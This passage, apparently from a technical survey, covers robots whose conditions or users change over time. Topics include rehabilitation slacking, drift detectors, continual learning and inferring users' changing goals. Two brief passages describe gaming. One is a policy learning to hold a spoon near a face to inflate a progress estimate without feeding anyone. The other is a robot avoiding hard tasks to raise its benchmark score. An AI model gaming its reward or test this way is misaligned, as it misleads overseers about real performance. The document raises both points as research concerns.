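A fixed update schedule serves people worst when their condition changes fastest. If an ability declines at a steady rate r and the robot's estimate is updated every T months, the estimate is wrong by rT/2 on average and by rT just before each update. For example, if two users' grip strength falls by one and four percentage points a month, and updates come every six months, the average error is 3 points for the first user and 12 for the second, rising to 6 and 24 just before an update. The second user would need an update every six weeks to be served as well as the first. An average over all users would hide this inequality. Yang and colleagues recommend reporting success separately for groups of users, for example by level of impairment, which would at least make the difference visible.

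Letting users change the settings themselves only partly solves the problem. *Responsible Personalisation* points out that these settings stay the same until the user revisits them, which puts people who lack the time, confidence or technical skill at a disadvantage. Illness makes this worse, because the woman's settings need changing most in the months when she is most tired. If the menu requires a steady hand, she may be unable to change the setting that would make the robot usable again.

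In a factory, an outdated system can also shift blame onto the operator. Adigun and colleagues observe that operators have to rely on learned components with little or no objective feedback about how well these perform in that particular workplace. If the sorting cell performs worse in dim light, the operator has to catch more mistakes, probably without knowing why there are more. When one gets through, the operator's failure to correct it is what people see most easily, even though the operator chose neither the threshold nor the lamp's maintenance schedule. Perlo and colleagues describe responsibility for harm caused by highly autonomous machines as unsettled. Where it is unsettled, the person who was standing next to the robot is easy to blame. Yang and colleagues propose giving every safety control a named owner and logging human takeovers separately from automatic fallbacks and emergency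 stops. An investigator could then see whether the operator had been taking over from the system more and more often in the weeks before an accident.

### Rehabilitation robots and the effort people stop making

Rehabilitation researchers have measured one of these harms, which occurs when a robot keeps helping although the person could do more. After a stroke or spinal injury, a therapy robot guides the patient's arm or leg through a movement so that the patient relearns it. The patient's own effort is essential to the treatment. *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke* defines slacking as a slow, automatic reduction in effort when the error in the movement is small. A robot that keeps the hand on course keeps this error small, so the nervous system gradually contributes less, and the patient may not notice.

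*Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury* describes an experiment in which a controller used errors in a reaching task to model each stroke patient's weakness, then supplied the missing force. Even though the controller adapted to each patient, the patients let it do most of the work of lifting the arm. When the researchers changed it to reduce its force whenever the error was small, the patients made more effort and the error increased only slightly.

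Controllers of this sort are known as assist-as-needed. In its simplest form, the rule for updating the help after each movement is

Aᵢ₊₁ = f Aᵢ + g eᵢ

where Aᵢ is the assistance during movement i and eᵢ the error, meaning how far the movement fell short of its target. The gain g sets how strongly the robot responds to an error. The forgetting factor f, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old assistance carries over. If the patient makes no errors, the assistance shrinks by the same proportion every time. With f = 0.9 it halves in about seven movements. With f = 1 it never shrinks at all, so the robot keeps giving help that the patient needed once.

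A forgetting factor below 1 may still be too high, because people forget as well. *Human-robot cooperative movement training* uses an average human forgetting factor of 0.76, which means that without errors a person's learned correction halves in two to three movements. If the robot's factor is 0.9, the person gives up effort faster than the robot withdraws help. Suppose the person's correction H follows the same rule, with its own factor and gain. Both corrections settle where the amount lost after each movement equals the amount that the error adds, so that

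A/H = (gᵣ/gₕ) × (1 − fₕ)/(1 − fᵣ)

where r marks the robot and h the human. With equal gains and the factors 0.90 and 0.76, the robot ends up supplying 0.24/0.10 = 2.4 times as much correction as the person. If the robot's factor were 0.60, it would supply only 0.6 times as much. A robot with fᵣ = 1 would eventually supply all of it.

*Human-robot cooperative movement training* tested the unfavourable setting on four people. They walked with a robot that imposed a virtual impairment, a force field that disturbed the height of their steps, while the assist-as-needed controller helped them against it with a forgetting factor of 0.90. The paper's equations predicted that the robot would take over completely. Once the walking had settled, the robot's help cancelled 62%, 88%, 99% and 117% of the impairment for the four subjects. When the researchers removed the force field, the subjects showed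 much smaller after-effects than people who had faced the field in full. After-effects are the misplaced corrections people keep making after a disturbance ends, and they are a sign of learning. The smaller after-effects indicate that the subjects had learned little about coping without the robot's help, although they had stepped well with it.

Later studies broadly agree, though many are small. In *Performance-based robotic assistance during rhythmic arm exercises*, the robot adjusted its help to how smoothly two patients moved. Slacking would have forced the robot to help more, but after an initial settling period its help didn't rise over five trials. *A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation* reports an analysis of clinical data by Casadio and Sanguineti in which patients who slacked more also improved less on a standard test of motor impairment. This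 is a correlation, and patients with less capacity to recover may also rely more on the robot.

*Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke* mentions only two clinical trials in which robot therapy did significantly worse than the therapy it was compared with. One used an early version of the Lokomat, a machine that moves a person's legs on a treadmill, with no active measure against slacking. In the other, a robot moved the wrists of patients who stayed passive. Both results fit the theory, but slacking may not be the only reason for them. The two trials also come from one expert's knowledge of the field rather than a systematic search.

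The lesson applies only partly to other robots. A therapy robot that helps too much defeats the purpose of the exercise, which is the patient's effort. At dinner, the robot in the woman's home is meant to help her eat. If it followed the same rule, it would keep reducing its help until she spilled something, and as her disease progressed, it would keep registering her growing weakness through spills. That pressure may help someone who is recovering, but for her it would mostly mean spilled food and wasted energy.

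### When it is right to leave a system alone

There is a good case for not changing a robot that works, because test results apply only to the configuration that was tested. Yang and colleagues recommend that developers freeze and record the whole configuration before the robot goes into service, including the model, surrounding software, firmware, calibration, safety controller and intended conditions of use. If the team then changes any part of it, the test results no longer cover the robot that people are working beside. An update therefore has to improve the robot's behaviour enough to justify repeating the tests.

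Predictable behaviour is also valuable in itself. Operators learn where the arm will go and when it is safe to reach in, and the user who could talk without summoning the feeding robot's fork relied on its detector staying the same. Fixed movements can be useful even in rehabilitation, where fixed help can do harm. *Model Predictive Control-Based Assist-as-Needed Strategy for Reducing Motor Slacking in Robot-Assisted Rehabilitation* proposes an adaptive controller, but notes that controllers which follow a set path provide safe, predictable motion and a guaranteed level of task completion, especially for severely impaired patients. Fixed help is less likely to make patients slack if they can't yet move their arm, because they have little effort to withdraw.

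A robot's success rate can fall even when its policy stays the same. Yang and colleagues describe a hypothetical warehouse robot that succeeds in 96% of tasks overall but in only 78% when the light is low and the shelf is partly hidden. Those conditions make up 5% of its work, and it succeeds in 97% of its other tasks. If winter evenings and fuller shelves raised their share to 30%, the same policy's overall success rate would drop to about 91%. To address the weak spot, Yang and colleagues suggest collecting more data, improving the sensing or lighting, or restricting where the robot works. Only collecting more data would normally lead to a new policy.

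Leaving a robot's system unchanged is defensible if it was validated for the conditions likely to arise before the next review, and if the user's needs change little between reviews. Somebody must also check that conditions stay within the validated range and be able to restrict or stop the robot if they don't. A well-maintained factory cell can meet all of these requirements.

The hardest cases are those in which safety depends on a learned component. Yang and colleagues distinguish hazards that have a barrier independent of the learned policy, such as a mechanical limit or a safety-rated stop, from hazards that have none. Without such a barrier, changing the policy can invalidate part of the safety evidence, and drift can invalidate the same evidence while the policy stays the same. So although there is a strong reason not to update the policy, leaving it alone isn't safe either. It is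 better to add an independent barrier. The developers can then decide whether to update the policy based on how well it serves the user, although they still have to check the barrier's sensors and timing as conditions change.

For the woman with the muscle disease, freezing the system can work only between reviews. An independent limit on the arm's speed and force can protect her from a hard blow for the whole three years, as long as somebody lowers it if she becomes more fragile, but it doesn't help the robot detect that she now needs help with her cup.

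## Detecting changed conditions and relearning

Before anyone can repair, restrict or retrain a robot that has left its validated conditions, a person or a monitoring system has to detect the change. Engineers can periodically inspect the work cell or home. Between inspections, the robot's software can monitor whether the inputs resemble the training data, how uncertain the model is, and how the robot's actions turn out.

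### What each signal misses

To monitor inputs, developers store a summary of the training data and have the software measure how far each new input lies from it. In the sorting cell, that could be the distance between a new colour histogram and the closest ones from training. If the lamp fades, the distance grows with the first dimly lit object, before the arm makes a mistake and without anyone having to label it. But the distance stays the same if the operator begins sorting by size instead of colour, or if the gripper is worn, because neither changes the histograms. The method also raises alarms about harmless changes, such as a new tablecloth under a feeding robot's plate. *SAFE* (2025), a paper on a failure detector for general-purpose robot policies, argues against treating every departure from past successes as a failure, because such robots often face unfamiliar tasks and can complete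 some of them.

The sorting cell already uses the classifier's uncertainty to decide when to ask for help. When the lights went out, the histograms became ambiguous, the classifier's largest probability dropped below the threshold K, and the cell began asking the operator. But a classifier can also be confident and wrong. If a dim red object produces nearly the same histogram as the blue objects in training, the classifier may give blue a probability of 0.9, and the arm will put the object in the blue box without asking. The cell also can't detect a new sorting rule this way, because the rule doesn't change the classifier's probabilities.

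Outcomes such as dropped objects, unfinished tasks and corrections by people can reveal a faded lamp, a new sorting rule or a worn gripper, since all of these eventually cause mistakes. However, this evidence comes only after a mistake, which is too late if the mistake injures someone. Corrections also require people to notice mistakes and make the effort to correct them. An operator who has stopped watching the arm won't do so, and a home user may find correcting an error more tiring than the error itself.

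All three signals can be absent even as the robot becomes misaligned. For example, the robot might keep feeding the woman with the muscle disease after a treatment has restored some of her grip. Unless she objects, nothing in the data shows that she would rather feed herself.

### Counting corrections

A single correction says little, because even a well-adjusted cell makes mistakes. A cumulative-sum detector adds up the evidence from many objects. Suppose the operator normally corrects 5% of the arm's placements and the engineer wants to know if the rate has risen to 20%. After each placement, the software updates a running total:

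S = max(0, S + x − 0.05 − 0.075)

The value of x is 1 if the operator corrects the robot and 0 otherwise. The normal correction rate is 0.05, and the 0.075 is an allowance equal to half the gap between 5% and 20%. Each correction adds 0.875 to S, and each uncorrected placement subtracts 0.125, though S never goes below zero. At the normal rate, S loses 0.075 per object on average and keeps returning to zero. At 20%, it gains 0.075 per object on average, so an alarm set at 3 should sound after roughly 3/0.075 = 40 objects. If S starts at zero, the average is about 34 because the floor at zero cancels some of the subtractions.

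A lower threshold gives an earlier alarm, but at a steep price. The table assumes that corrections occur independently of one another.

| Alarm threshold | Average delay after a rise to 20% | Average gap between false alarms at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 objects | 86 objects |
| 2 | 21 objects | 459 objects |
| 3 | 34 objects | 2,758 objects |

If an object arrives every ten seconds, a threshold of 3 produces a false alarm about once a shift, while a threshold of 1 produces one every 14 minutes. At the lower threshold, two corrections trigger an alarm if the second comes within seven objects of the first. Operators soon learn to ignore alarms that are false this often. If the alarms start retraining automatically, the cell will keep altering a policy that was working.

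Real corrections may also cluster. Rimawi and Todescato sorted their objects by colour and fed them in red first, then green, then blue. If the classifier had trouble only with blue, the corrections would all occur close together, and false alarms would be more frequent than in the table.

Their own monitor used a simpler rule, which treated five consecutive objects that needed the operator as the start of a disruption. This rule catches a collapse within five objects but is nearly useless for a moderate decline. If a random 20% of objects need the operator, a run of five occurs only after about 3,900 objects on average. A cell could reasonably run both tests.

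The cumulative sum still relies on an attentive operator. If the arm gets 20% of placements wrong but the operator catches only half of the errors, the correction rate rises to 10%. S then tends to fall, and the average delay at a threshold of 3 grows from 34 objects to about 198. An engineer can reduce this weakness by asking the operator to check a random sample of placements, even when the arm seems to be doing well.

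### Failure detectors for learned policies

Counting wrong boxes is not enough for larger robots. Many now run vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *SAFE* reports that these models have success rates of 80–90% on tasks from their training but only 30–60% on new ones, so a robot needs warning of failure early enough to stop, back up or ask for help.

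Its detector uses the values in the policy's last layer, just before the policy turns them into an action. When a policy is failing, these values tend to fall in the same region, even across different tasks. A small network with one or two layers converts them into a failure score. To train it, developers only have to label each whole attempt as a success or a failure, without marking when it went wrong. In one version, the score accumulates over an attempt, somewhat as S accumulates over objects, but without the subtraction.

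The researchers tested this on a physical Franka arm with 13 tasks, using 30 successful and 30 failed attempts at each. They left three randomly chosen tasks out of the detector's training and repeated the comparison with five different splits. The accumulating version performed best of the methods compared. In the examples shown, it raised an alarm after the policy had frozen or an object had slipped from the gripper.

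In simulation, the same version rated the failed attempt as more suspicious than the successful one in 78.0% of pairs from unfamiliar tasks, where guessing would score 50%. The best alternative, which compares internal values with stored examples of success and failure, scored 73.9%. Measures of uncertainty based on the policy's output probabilities scored only 54% to 62%. For one of the policies, OpenVLA, they were barely better than guessing, which is a good reason not to rely on a robot's own confidence.

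Methods that generate several possible actions and check whether they agree slightly outperformed the new detector in two of the four simulated settings. But in timing tests on two policies, sampling ten actions instead of one slowed them by factors of 1.5 and 2.2, whereas reading the internal values added less than a millisecond.

A detector also needs an alarm threshold. *SAFE* sets it by conformal prediction, a statistical method that here uses the scores from past successful attempts. The developer chooses a false-alarm rate α, say 5%, and the method sets an upper limit on the score for each moment of an attempt, so that no more than 5% of new successful attempts should cross it at any point. This guarantee assumes the new attempts come from the same conditions as the old ones. Drift breaks that assumption, so a limit calibrated in a bright kitchen may produce far more false alarms in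 a dim one. The guarantee also does not limit how many failures the detector misses.

Even a low false-alarm rate can be a nuisance when failures are rare. Suppose a robot fails in 5 of 100 attempts, and its detector catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of successes. The detector will raise about four correct alarms and almost five false ones.

A drawback of training on failures is that someone has to collect them. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) compared methods for single-task policies, and the two that performed best learn what normal experience looks like. When *SAFE* adapted both to robots with many tasks, they did well on familiar tasks but dropped to 66 and 71 on unfamiliar ones. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses perturbations to estimate uncertainty, *SAFECAST* (2026) trains and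 calibrates its detector with contrast sets, and *ReAP* (2026) is designed to predict the risk of an action instead of recognising a failure on camera.

These detectors evaluate one attempt at a time, and a single failed grasp doesn't mean that conditions have drifted. The software could detect drift by feeding their alarms into a cumulative sum, as the sorting cell does with corrections. After an isolated alarm, the robot can often recover without changing its policy. CycleVLA, a system described by Nguyen and colleagues, checks progress when the robot moves from one part of a task to the next. If it predicts a failure, the robot goes back to an earlier step and tries again.

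### Finding the cause of a correction

How to repair the robot after an alarm depends on what went wrong. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) uses a person's correction of the robot to narrow down the cause. In the paper's example, an arm carries a cup of coffee across a table and should keep away from a laptop. The robot plans its path using features, such as the distance to the laptop, that it learned while the laptop was in one place. When someone moves the laptop, the user has to push the arm away from it.

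The software first checks whether any known feature could explain the push. It calculates the smallest push u* that would have changed the feature values as much as the actual push u did. Its confidence that it has understood the correction is

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push and λ sets how strongly people prefer to save effort. If u is close to u*, the person pushed about as hard as the feature required, so confidence is high and the robot can simply give that feature more weight. If the features don't change at all, the smallest sufficient push is zero. A person who pushed hard must then have cared about something that the robot's features don't capture at that spot.

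When confidence is low, the software repeats the calculation as if the laptop were still in its old place. In the simulated test, the laptop and vase features both totaled zero along the original and corrected paths, so neither could explain the push. After the software shifted both paths to the laptop's old surroundings, the laptop feature fell from 20.13 on the original path to 18.6 on the corrected one, while the vase feature stayed at zero. The software therefore linked the push to the laptop and moved the laptop feature to the new location. If no feature had explained the push even after the shift, the robot would have asked the person to demonstrate what was missing.

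This distinction matters for later learning because a robot that adds a new feature every time an object moves collects near-duplicates and may attach the next correction to the wrong one. The evidence is still limited because the arm was simulated and a person applied the corrections with a cursor. The method also assumes that each push concerns only one feature, which would be false if someone pushed the arm away from a laptop and a child's hand at the same time.

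### Learning from corrections during work

When the cause calls for a new policy, corrections can supply the training data. Nguyen and colleagues describe HIL-SERL, a system that trains physical robot arms this way. The robot starts with 20 to 30 human demonstrations and a vision component that developers have already trained. It then tries the task while an operator watches and takes over when necessary. The system saves each correction in two stores, one for human demonstrations and one for the robot's recent experience, and draws half of every training batch from each. Because the demonstration store is much smaller, each human example gets far more weight than an ordinary attempt by the robot.

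The arms reached 100% success on a range of dexterous tasks after 1 to 2.5 hours of practice, by which time the operator no longer had to intervene. Without corrections, success was 49%, even with ten times as many demonstrations. Corrections probably helped because they show how to recover from the particular problems this robot runs into, which demonstrations of a task going well do not cover.

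Those were new tasks learned under supervision rather than established tasks that had drifted. DayDreamer, another system in the same survey, comes closer to drift. A four-legged robot learned to stand and walk in about an hour, using a learned model of its surroundings to generate many imagined movements from each real one. It then learned within ten minutes to withstand light pushes and get back up after hard ones. That is quick, but the robot fell while learning, which would be unacceptable for a robot holding a hot drink next to someone.

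An operator trying to finish a shift, unlike a supervisor teaching the robot, may correct only the errors that get in the way. The robot then learns from a skewed sample, and some of its worst recurring errors may never appear in the data.

### How the sorting cell recovered

Rimawi and Todescato's experiments with the sorting cell were an early attempt to follow a collaborative robot through disruption and recovery. During a steady period of 34 objects, the arm had always sorted at least two of the last five by itself, so they set 40% as the minimum acceptable level of autonomy. After they switched off the lights and autonomy fell to zero, they counted the cell as recovered once autonomy had stayed above this minimum for at least as long as the original steady period.

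The cell did well by this standard: its autonomy was acceptable 72% of the time over the 82 objects of the disrupted period. Yet the operator still handled 54% of those objects. Both figures can be true because the standard is lenient enough to pass a cell that leaves three objects in five to the operator. The 54% figure is more useful to a manager who wants to know if the operator can keep up.

*GResilience* (2023) had already proposed managing such a recovery by weighing it against energy use. Rimawi developed the idea in the dissertation by adding software that decides whether the arm or the operator should classify each object during a disruption. He compared three ways of making this decision with the cell's usual threshold rule. The first adds up weighted scores for recovery and energy. The second treats the two aims as players in a game and looks for an equilibrium, where neither player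 would gain by changing its choice alone. In the third, a reinforcement-learning agent learns from rewards which choice to make.

He ran one physical experiment for each of the four methods, again switching off the lights. The simulations repeated each experiment 100 times, using either darkened images or images with tampered colour histograms. According to the dissertation, the added methods made recovery faster and steadier than the usual rule did and relied less on the operator. The reinforcement-learning agent did best, followed by the game and then the weighted score. The extra computing raised carbon dioxide emissions. Because each method had only one physical run, the ranking rests mostly on simulation, where stored labels replaced the operator.

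Recovery may also be harder in a factory than it was in the physical runs. Each run began with an untrained classifier, which had seen only a few dozen objects when the lights went out. The classifier's learning rate, meaning how much each new example changes it, shrinks as training continues. If it kept shrinking for months, the same operator would need many more placements to teach the cell what red looks like in the dark. This follows from the training method, but the experiments didn't test it.

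### Learning fast without forgetting

A high learning rate would help the cell adjust to the dark, but it would also make it lose what it knew about bright light. The simplest case is a running average that moves a fraction a of the way towards each new example y:

m ← m + a(y − m)

The average covers 90% of a lasting change after seven examples with a = 0.3 and after 22 with a = 0.1. But the faster average also loses its old value three times as quickly, and a single careless placement by the operator shifts it three times as far. No value of a gives quick learning, long memory and resistance to mistakes.

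Neural networks can also lose old skills when they learn new ones, because different skills share the same parameters. Training a home robot to open a new cupboard can change parameters that it also uses to hold a cup. Nguyen and colleagues report a result from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot learns a series of tasks. Plain training on one task after another was better at carrying knowledge over to new tasks than methods designed for lifelong learning, but it retained less of the old tasks. A developer who tests only the newest task would miss this forgetting and choose plain training.

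Replay deals with forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training data. The sorting cell could keep 20 bright images of each colour and train on a few of them whenever the operator places a dark object. When the lights came back on, it would still recognise the old colours. This works only if the classifier can distinguish the two situations. If a bright blue object and a dark red one have the same histogram, the engineer also has to give the classifier a measurement of the light.

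Whether the cell should replay old labels depends on what has changed. If a lamp has faded, the labels are still correct and worth replaying. If the task has switched to sorting by size, they are out of date and the cell should not replay them. Nguyen and colleagues therefore argue that physical robots sometimes need to forget, and they list selective forgetting among the field's open problems.

Another solution is to store skills separately. LOTUS, which the survey also covers, divides demonstrations into short skills, adds new ones to a growing library and uses a controller to choose among them. On a benchmark of 50 tasks with a physical robot, it transferred knowledge to new tasks 11% better than a replay method and did less damage to old skills. A related system, LEGION, adds a new component to its memory when a task doesn't resemble earlier ones. Over ten manipulation tasks, it reportedly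 had no forgetting on average and a success rate of 84%. The drawback of separate storage is that the store keeps growing, and a robot that picks the wrong skill from it will fail even if it has forgotten nothing.

### Small modules that can be removed

Developers can also leave the original policy untouched and train a small addition. In ResFiT, another of the surveyed systems, the robot's action is

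a = π₀(x) + r(x)

where π₀ is the frozen original policy and r a learned correction to each movement. The robot learns r from nothing more than whether each attempt succeeded. The method let a humanoid with dexterous hands learn on the physical robot to pass objects from one hand to the other. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as the first successful real-world reinforcement learning on such a machine. Since the robot has to learn only a correction, it has far less to explore than if it retrained the whole policy.

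Setting r to zero restores the old policy exactly. Developers can also cap the size of r so that the arm stays within a fixed distance of the movement they tested. But a three-centimetre cap does not protect someone whose hand is two centimetres away, and the combined policy still needs checking before the robot works beside people.

For large models, the addition is often an adapter. A layer of the network multiplies its input by a large table of numbers, W. The adapter leaves W unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables, B and A, so the layer uses W + BA. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, B has eight columns, and A has eight rows, the developers train 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

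Adapters can still interfere with each other. SkillsCrafter reduces this by keeping part of each new adapter mathematically independent of the earlier ones. Over 18 manipulation skills, it succeeded in 52.0% of attempts and lost 16.0% to forgetting, compared with 50.0% and 20.8% for the best alternative that combined adapters. It still failed in almost half its attempts, which is too often for a robot that helps people at home.

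A removable module would suit the sorting cell, where the change is temporary. The engineer could train one for the dark, turn it on when a light sensor reads low, and turn it off after replacing the lamp. The cell would then avoid the second failure that occurred when the lights came back. A progressive disease is different because the woman's condition will probably never return to the state for which the developers trained the original policy. Adding modules year after year would leave her robot with a base policy that fits only her earlier condition.

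### Adjusting while the robot is in use

Some systems retrain a robot on the spot for the situation it faces. TTT-Parkour, by Nguyen and colleagues, does this on a physical humanoid. The robot films unfamiliar ground with a depth camera, software turns the recording into a simulated copy, and the policy practises there before the robot tries the real ground. The process takes less than ten minutes, and it enabled the robot to cross wedges, stakes and narrow beams where it had previously failed. Falls during practice happen in simulation, which makes the approach attractive for robots near people. However, TTT-Parkour only has to simulate the shape of the ground, while a simulation of a shared kitchen would also have to include how the people in it move and react.

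Other systems keep learning during the task. EVOLVE-VLA uses a second model to estimate how much progress the robot has made and trains the policy to increase that estimate. It reached 20.8% success on unfamiliar tasks, while a policy trained only on demonstrations never succeeded. However, the method depends on an accurate estimate. For example, if the estimate rises whenever a spoon gets close to a face, the policy may learn to hold the spoon there without feeding anyone. The survey describes a related system that guards against this by also training on attempts that actually succeeded.

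Monitoring and relearning can form a single loop. Sentinel-VLA runs a small monitor continuously and saves slower reasoning for planning and suspected errors. It also looks for situations the robot handles badly, collects data there without human labels and trains on that data, using adapters that limit forgetting. Its real-world success rate was more than 30% higher than a strong comparison model's. This search needs limits when the robot works with people, because the robot is most likely to hurt someone in the situations it handles badly.

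### Four measures and a missing benchmark

Success after retraining doesn't show how long the robot was unreliable, what it forgot or whether it was ever unsafe on the way. Nguyen and colleagues propose four measures that follow a robot over time:

- Adaptation rate, η = 1/Δ, where Δ is the number of update steps until performance is back to at least (1 − ε) of its level before the drift. The tolerance ε is a small number that the evaluator chooses.
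- Forgetting rate, φ, the average over earlier skills of the best past performance minus the present performance.
- Transient cost, A, the performance lost while adapting, which is the sum of the shortfalls at every step from the drift to recovery.
- Safety-regression rate, σ, the share of update steps at which the system breaks one of its protected safety constraints.

In an invented example of how they work, the sorting cell updates its policy once an hour and normally sorts 90% of objects correctly without help. When a lamp fades, that share falls to 40% in the hour of the change, then rises to 60%, 75% and 87% over the next three hours. With ε = 0.05, the cell has recovered once the share is at least 0.95 × 90% = 85.5%, which it reaches three hours after the change. The adaptation rate is therefore 1/3, or about 0.33 per hour.

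The transient cost is 0.50 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.98. At 100 objects an hour, the operator had to handle or correct 98 more objects than usual. A cell that dropped to 10% for three hours, starting with the hour of the change, and then jumped to 87% would have the same adaptation rate but a transient cost of 3 × 0.80 + 0.03 = 2.43, so the rate alone is a poor guide to the operator's workload.

To measure forgetting, the engineer has to retest the old skills, for example with stored images from before the lamp faded. Suppose accuracy on red objects has fallen from 92% to 80%, on green from 90% to 86%, and on blue from 88% to 60%. The forgetting rate is the average loss, (0.12 + 0.04 + 0.28)/3, or about 0.15. This average doesn't show how large the loss on blue is, which would matter a great deal if the blue box were for sharp parts. For skills that protect people, the engineer should report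 each loss separately.

The measures also have gaps. If a robot's performance never drops below the target, which is the best possible result, Δ is zero and the adaptation rate is undefined. If the new conditions make the old level unattainable, even a perfectly adapted robot never counts as recovered. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that slow recovery can come from a poor learning method or from an especially hard change. An evaluator would have to put several systems through the same change to separate the two.

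Nguyen and colleagues found no accepted benchmark in which a humanoid must improve from its own experience while its surroundings and body keep changing. LIBERO comes closer than most because its tasks arrive in sequence, but it tests how knowledge carries over between tasks, not how a robot copes with wear or dimming light. The results from HIL-SERL, LOTUS and the sorting cell come from different tasks and use different measures, so they can't show which method handles drift best.

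A fixed test can reward the wrong behaviour, because a robot that chooses its own tasks can raise its score by avoiding the hard ones. The survey suggests building a benchmark from existing simulators and datasets, with controlled changes and a protected set of safety skills. It focuses on changes in the environment and the robot's body, but a benchmark for collaborative robots would also need to include people who get tired, change the sorting rule halfway through a shift or stop checking the arm.

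## Adapting to a changing person

A robot with a user model has to decide how much weight to give a new observation against everything it has already recorded about a person. For example, the woman with the muscle disease may prefer to feed herself at lunch or to let the robot feed her. At each lunch she either reaches for the spoon or waits for the robot to lift it. If her behaviour matches her preference four times out of five, each action favours the preference it matches by 4 to 1.

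If the software assumes that preferences never change, it multiplies the odds that she prefers to feed herself by four after every lunch at which she reaches for the spoon. Ten such lunches give odds of 4¹⁰, about a million to one. If her preference then changes, it takes ten lunches of equally strong evidence to the contrary to bring the odds back to even. Meanwhile, the robot leaves her to struggle with the spoon.

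The alternative is to allow for a change before each observation. Let p be the probability that she prefers to feed herself, and let the chance of a change between one lunch and the next be 5%. The software first calculates

q = 0.95p + 0.05(1 − p)

and then, if she waits for the robot, updates p to

p = 0.2q / (0.2q + 0.8(1 − q))

If she reaches for the spoon, 0.2 and 0.8 swap places. p levels off near 98% no matter how many times she feeds herself, because the allowance for change then cancels what each new lunch adds. One lunch when she doesn't reach for the spoon lowers p to about 78%, and a second lowers it to about 43%, at which point the robot should lean towards feeding her. The table shows the results for other assumed rates of change.

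| Assumed chance of change per lunch | After many consistent lunches | After one contrary lunch | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | over 99.99% (after ten) | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1% | 99.7% | 95% | 80% | 49% |
| 5% | 98% | 78% | 43% | 16% |
| 20% | 92% | 44% | 18% | 10% |

Because the estimate responds quickly, exceptions move it too. If she lets the robot feed her once because she has burnt her fingers, p falls to 78%, just as it would after a real change, and takes about three ordinary lunches to climb back to 98%. Her behaviour departs from her preference one time in five, so even if the preference never changes, two contrary lunches in a row will occur by chance about once every 30 lunches.

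A robot needs different methods for goals within a task and for preferences that last for months, because no single rate suits every kind of change. A diner can change her mind about a bite within seconds. But a preference that changes twice a year, observed at three meals a day, has about a 0.2% chance of changing between meals, and at that rate it takes five contrary meals for p to fall below one half.

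### Changing goals in the middle of a task

The calculation above has the same form as recursive Bayesian filtering, the main baseline in *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025). The filter relies mostly on the latest actions, which is a weakness when different goals share steps. Someone chopping vegetables could be making a salad or a stew, and the filter cannot determine which earlier steps still matter after a change of plan.

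Their own system starts with a goal bank, which lists every recipe the person might make, and a policy bank, which holds many possible sequences of steps for each recipe. The person and the robot take turns, and neither may repeat a step. The robot counts how many of the remaining recipes each possible step would serve. In an invented example, the person has fetched berries, which leaves a smoothie, a parfait and porridge with fruit. Fetching yoghurt would serve two of these, running the blender only one, and chopping an onion none.

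The robot takes the steps with high counts itself, because they are likely to help whatever the person is making. This soon leaves the person with steps that reveal the goal, such as starting the blender or boiling water for porridge. Ghose and colleagues call these differentiating actions. To choose its next step, the robot looks three turns ahead through a tree of possible moves, adds up the counts for its own turns only, and plans again after the person responds. If it also rewarded high counts on the person's turns, it would steer the person towards steps that reveal little.

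To detect a change of goal, the robot keeps up to three subsets of the person's past steps, each of which could belong to a single recipe. It adds every new step to all of them. As long as one subset still fits a sequence in the policy bank, the robot assumes that the goal is the same. If none fits, it infers that the goal has changed and searches the person's past steps for those that could be part of a new recipe. It drops the most specialised steps first, because a step like cooking pasta is less likely to be useful for the next dish than one like fetching fruit.

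Ghose and colleagues tested this with 30 recipes, which give 870 pairs of first and second goals. Some simulated cooks kept to one recipe, some switched once, and some switched and made mistakes in about one step in ten. When cooks switched, the system stopped guessing wrongly sooner than the recursive filter and two methods designed for fixed goals. When cooks never switched, the system and the recursive filter both made their last wrong guess around the middle of the task, so the system's advantage came mainly from handling the switch.

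The only physical test was a single demonstration in which one of the researchers, acting as the cook, began a berry smoothie and then changed to a fruit parfait. The robot detected the change when the yoghurt went into the glass instead of the blender, while the recursive filter did not adjust until the last step. The comparison counted a prediction as correct if the true recipe was among the three most likely.

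The robot can't detect a change of goal while the person's steps still fit the old one. It may also mistake an added ingredient for a change of recipe if no stored recipe contains that ingredient. Planning took two to five seconds for each robot step on a powerful graphics card, which is acceptable for fetching yoghurt but far too slow when a diner turns away from an approaching fork.

### Learning someone's habits over several days

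A robot that stays in a home can also learn when people usually do things and how they like to do them. In *COOPERA*, Ma, Lu and colleagues (2025) built a simulated household to study this. Each simulated day runs from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. in one-hour steps. A language model with a personality profile plays the resident. Every hour, the model chooses an intention, such as setting the dinner table, and divides it into tasks.

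The robot watches a video of the first task and must work out how to help with the rest. A model that handles images and text proposes several possible intentions, and a classifier trained on the resident's history discards the unlikely ones. The software then proposes and filters tasks in the same way. At the end of the day, the resident gives feedback on the help, which the software uses to revise a written profile of the resident's traits and habits and to retrain the classifiers for the next day.

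The score combines the share of the robot's help that the resident wanted with the share of the wanted help that the robot gave. If a resident wanted four kinds of help and the robot offered four, but only two of those were wanted, it would score 0.50. The robot scored 0.505 after five days with the same resident in the same home, and 0.465 when it followed the resident to a new home each day. In both cases, a real user would still have received a good deal of unwanted help.

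When the robot had only one person to learn, knowing what the resident had done earlier mattered more than the personality profile. The score in the single home fell to 0.452 when the classifiers could not use past intentions and tasks, but only to 0.481 when the robot did not infer the resident's traits. Experience with the resident also carried over well to unfamiliar homes. The robot scored 0.465 in a fifth home after learning in four others, compared with 0.269 without any earlier experience.

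The simulated residents do different things from day to day, but their profiles stay the same. Ma and colleagues therefore tested how well a robot gets to know a stable person, and their results don't show how soon it would detect a change in that person. Some of the robot's success may also come from the use of related versions of one language model, Llama, to run both the robot and the resident. When a different model controlled the robot, the single-home score fell slightly, to 0.487, though that model was also smaller.

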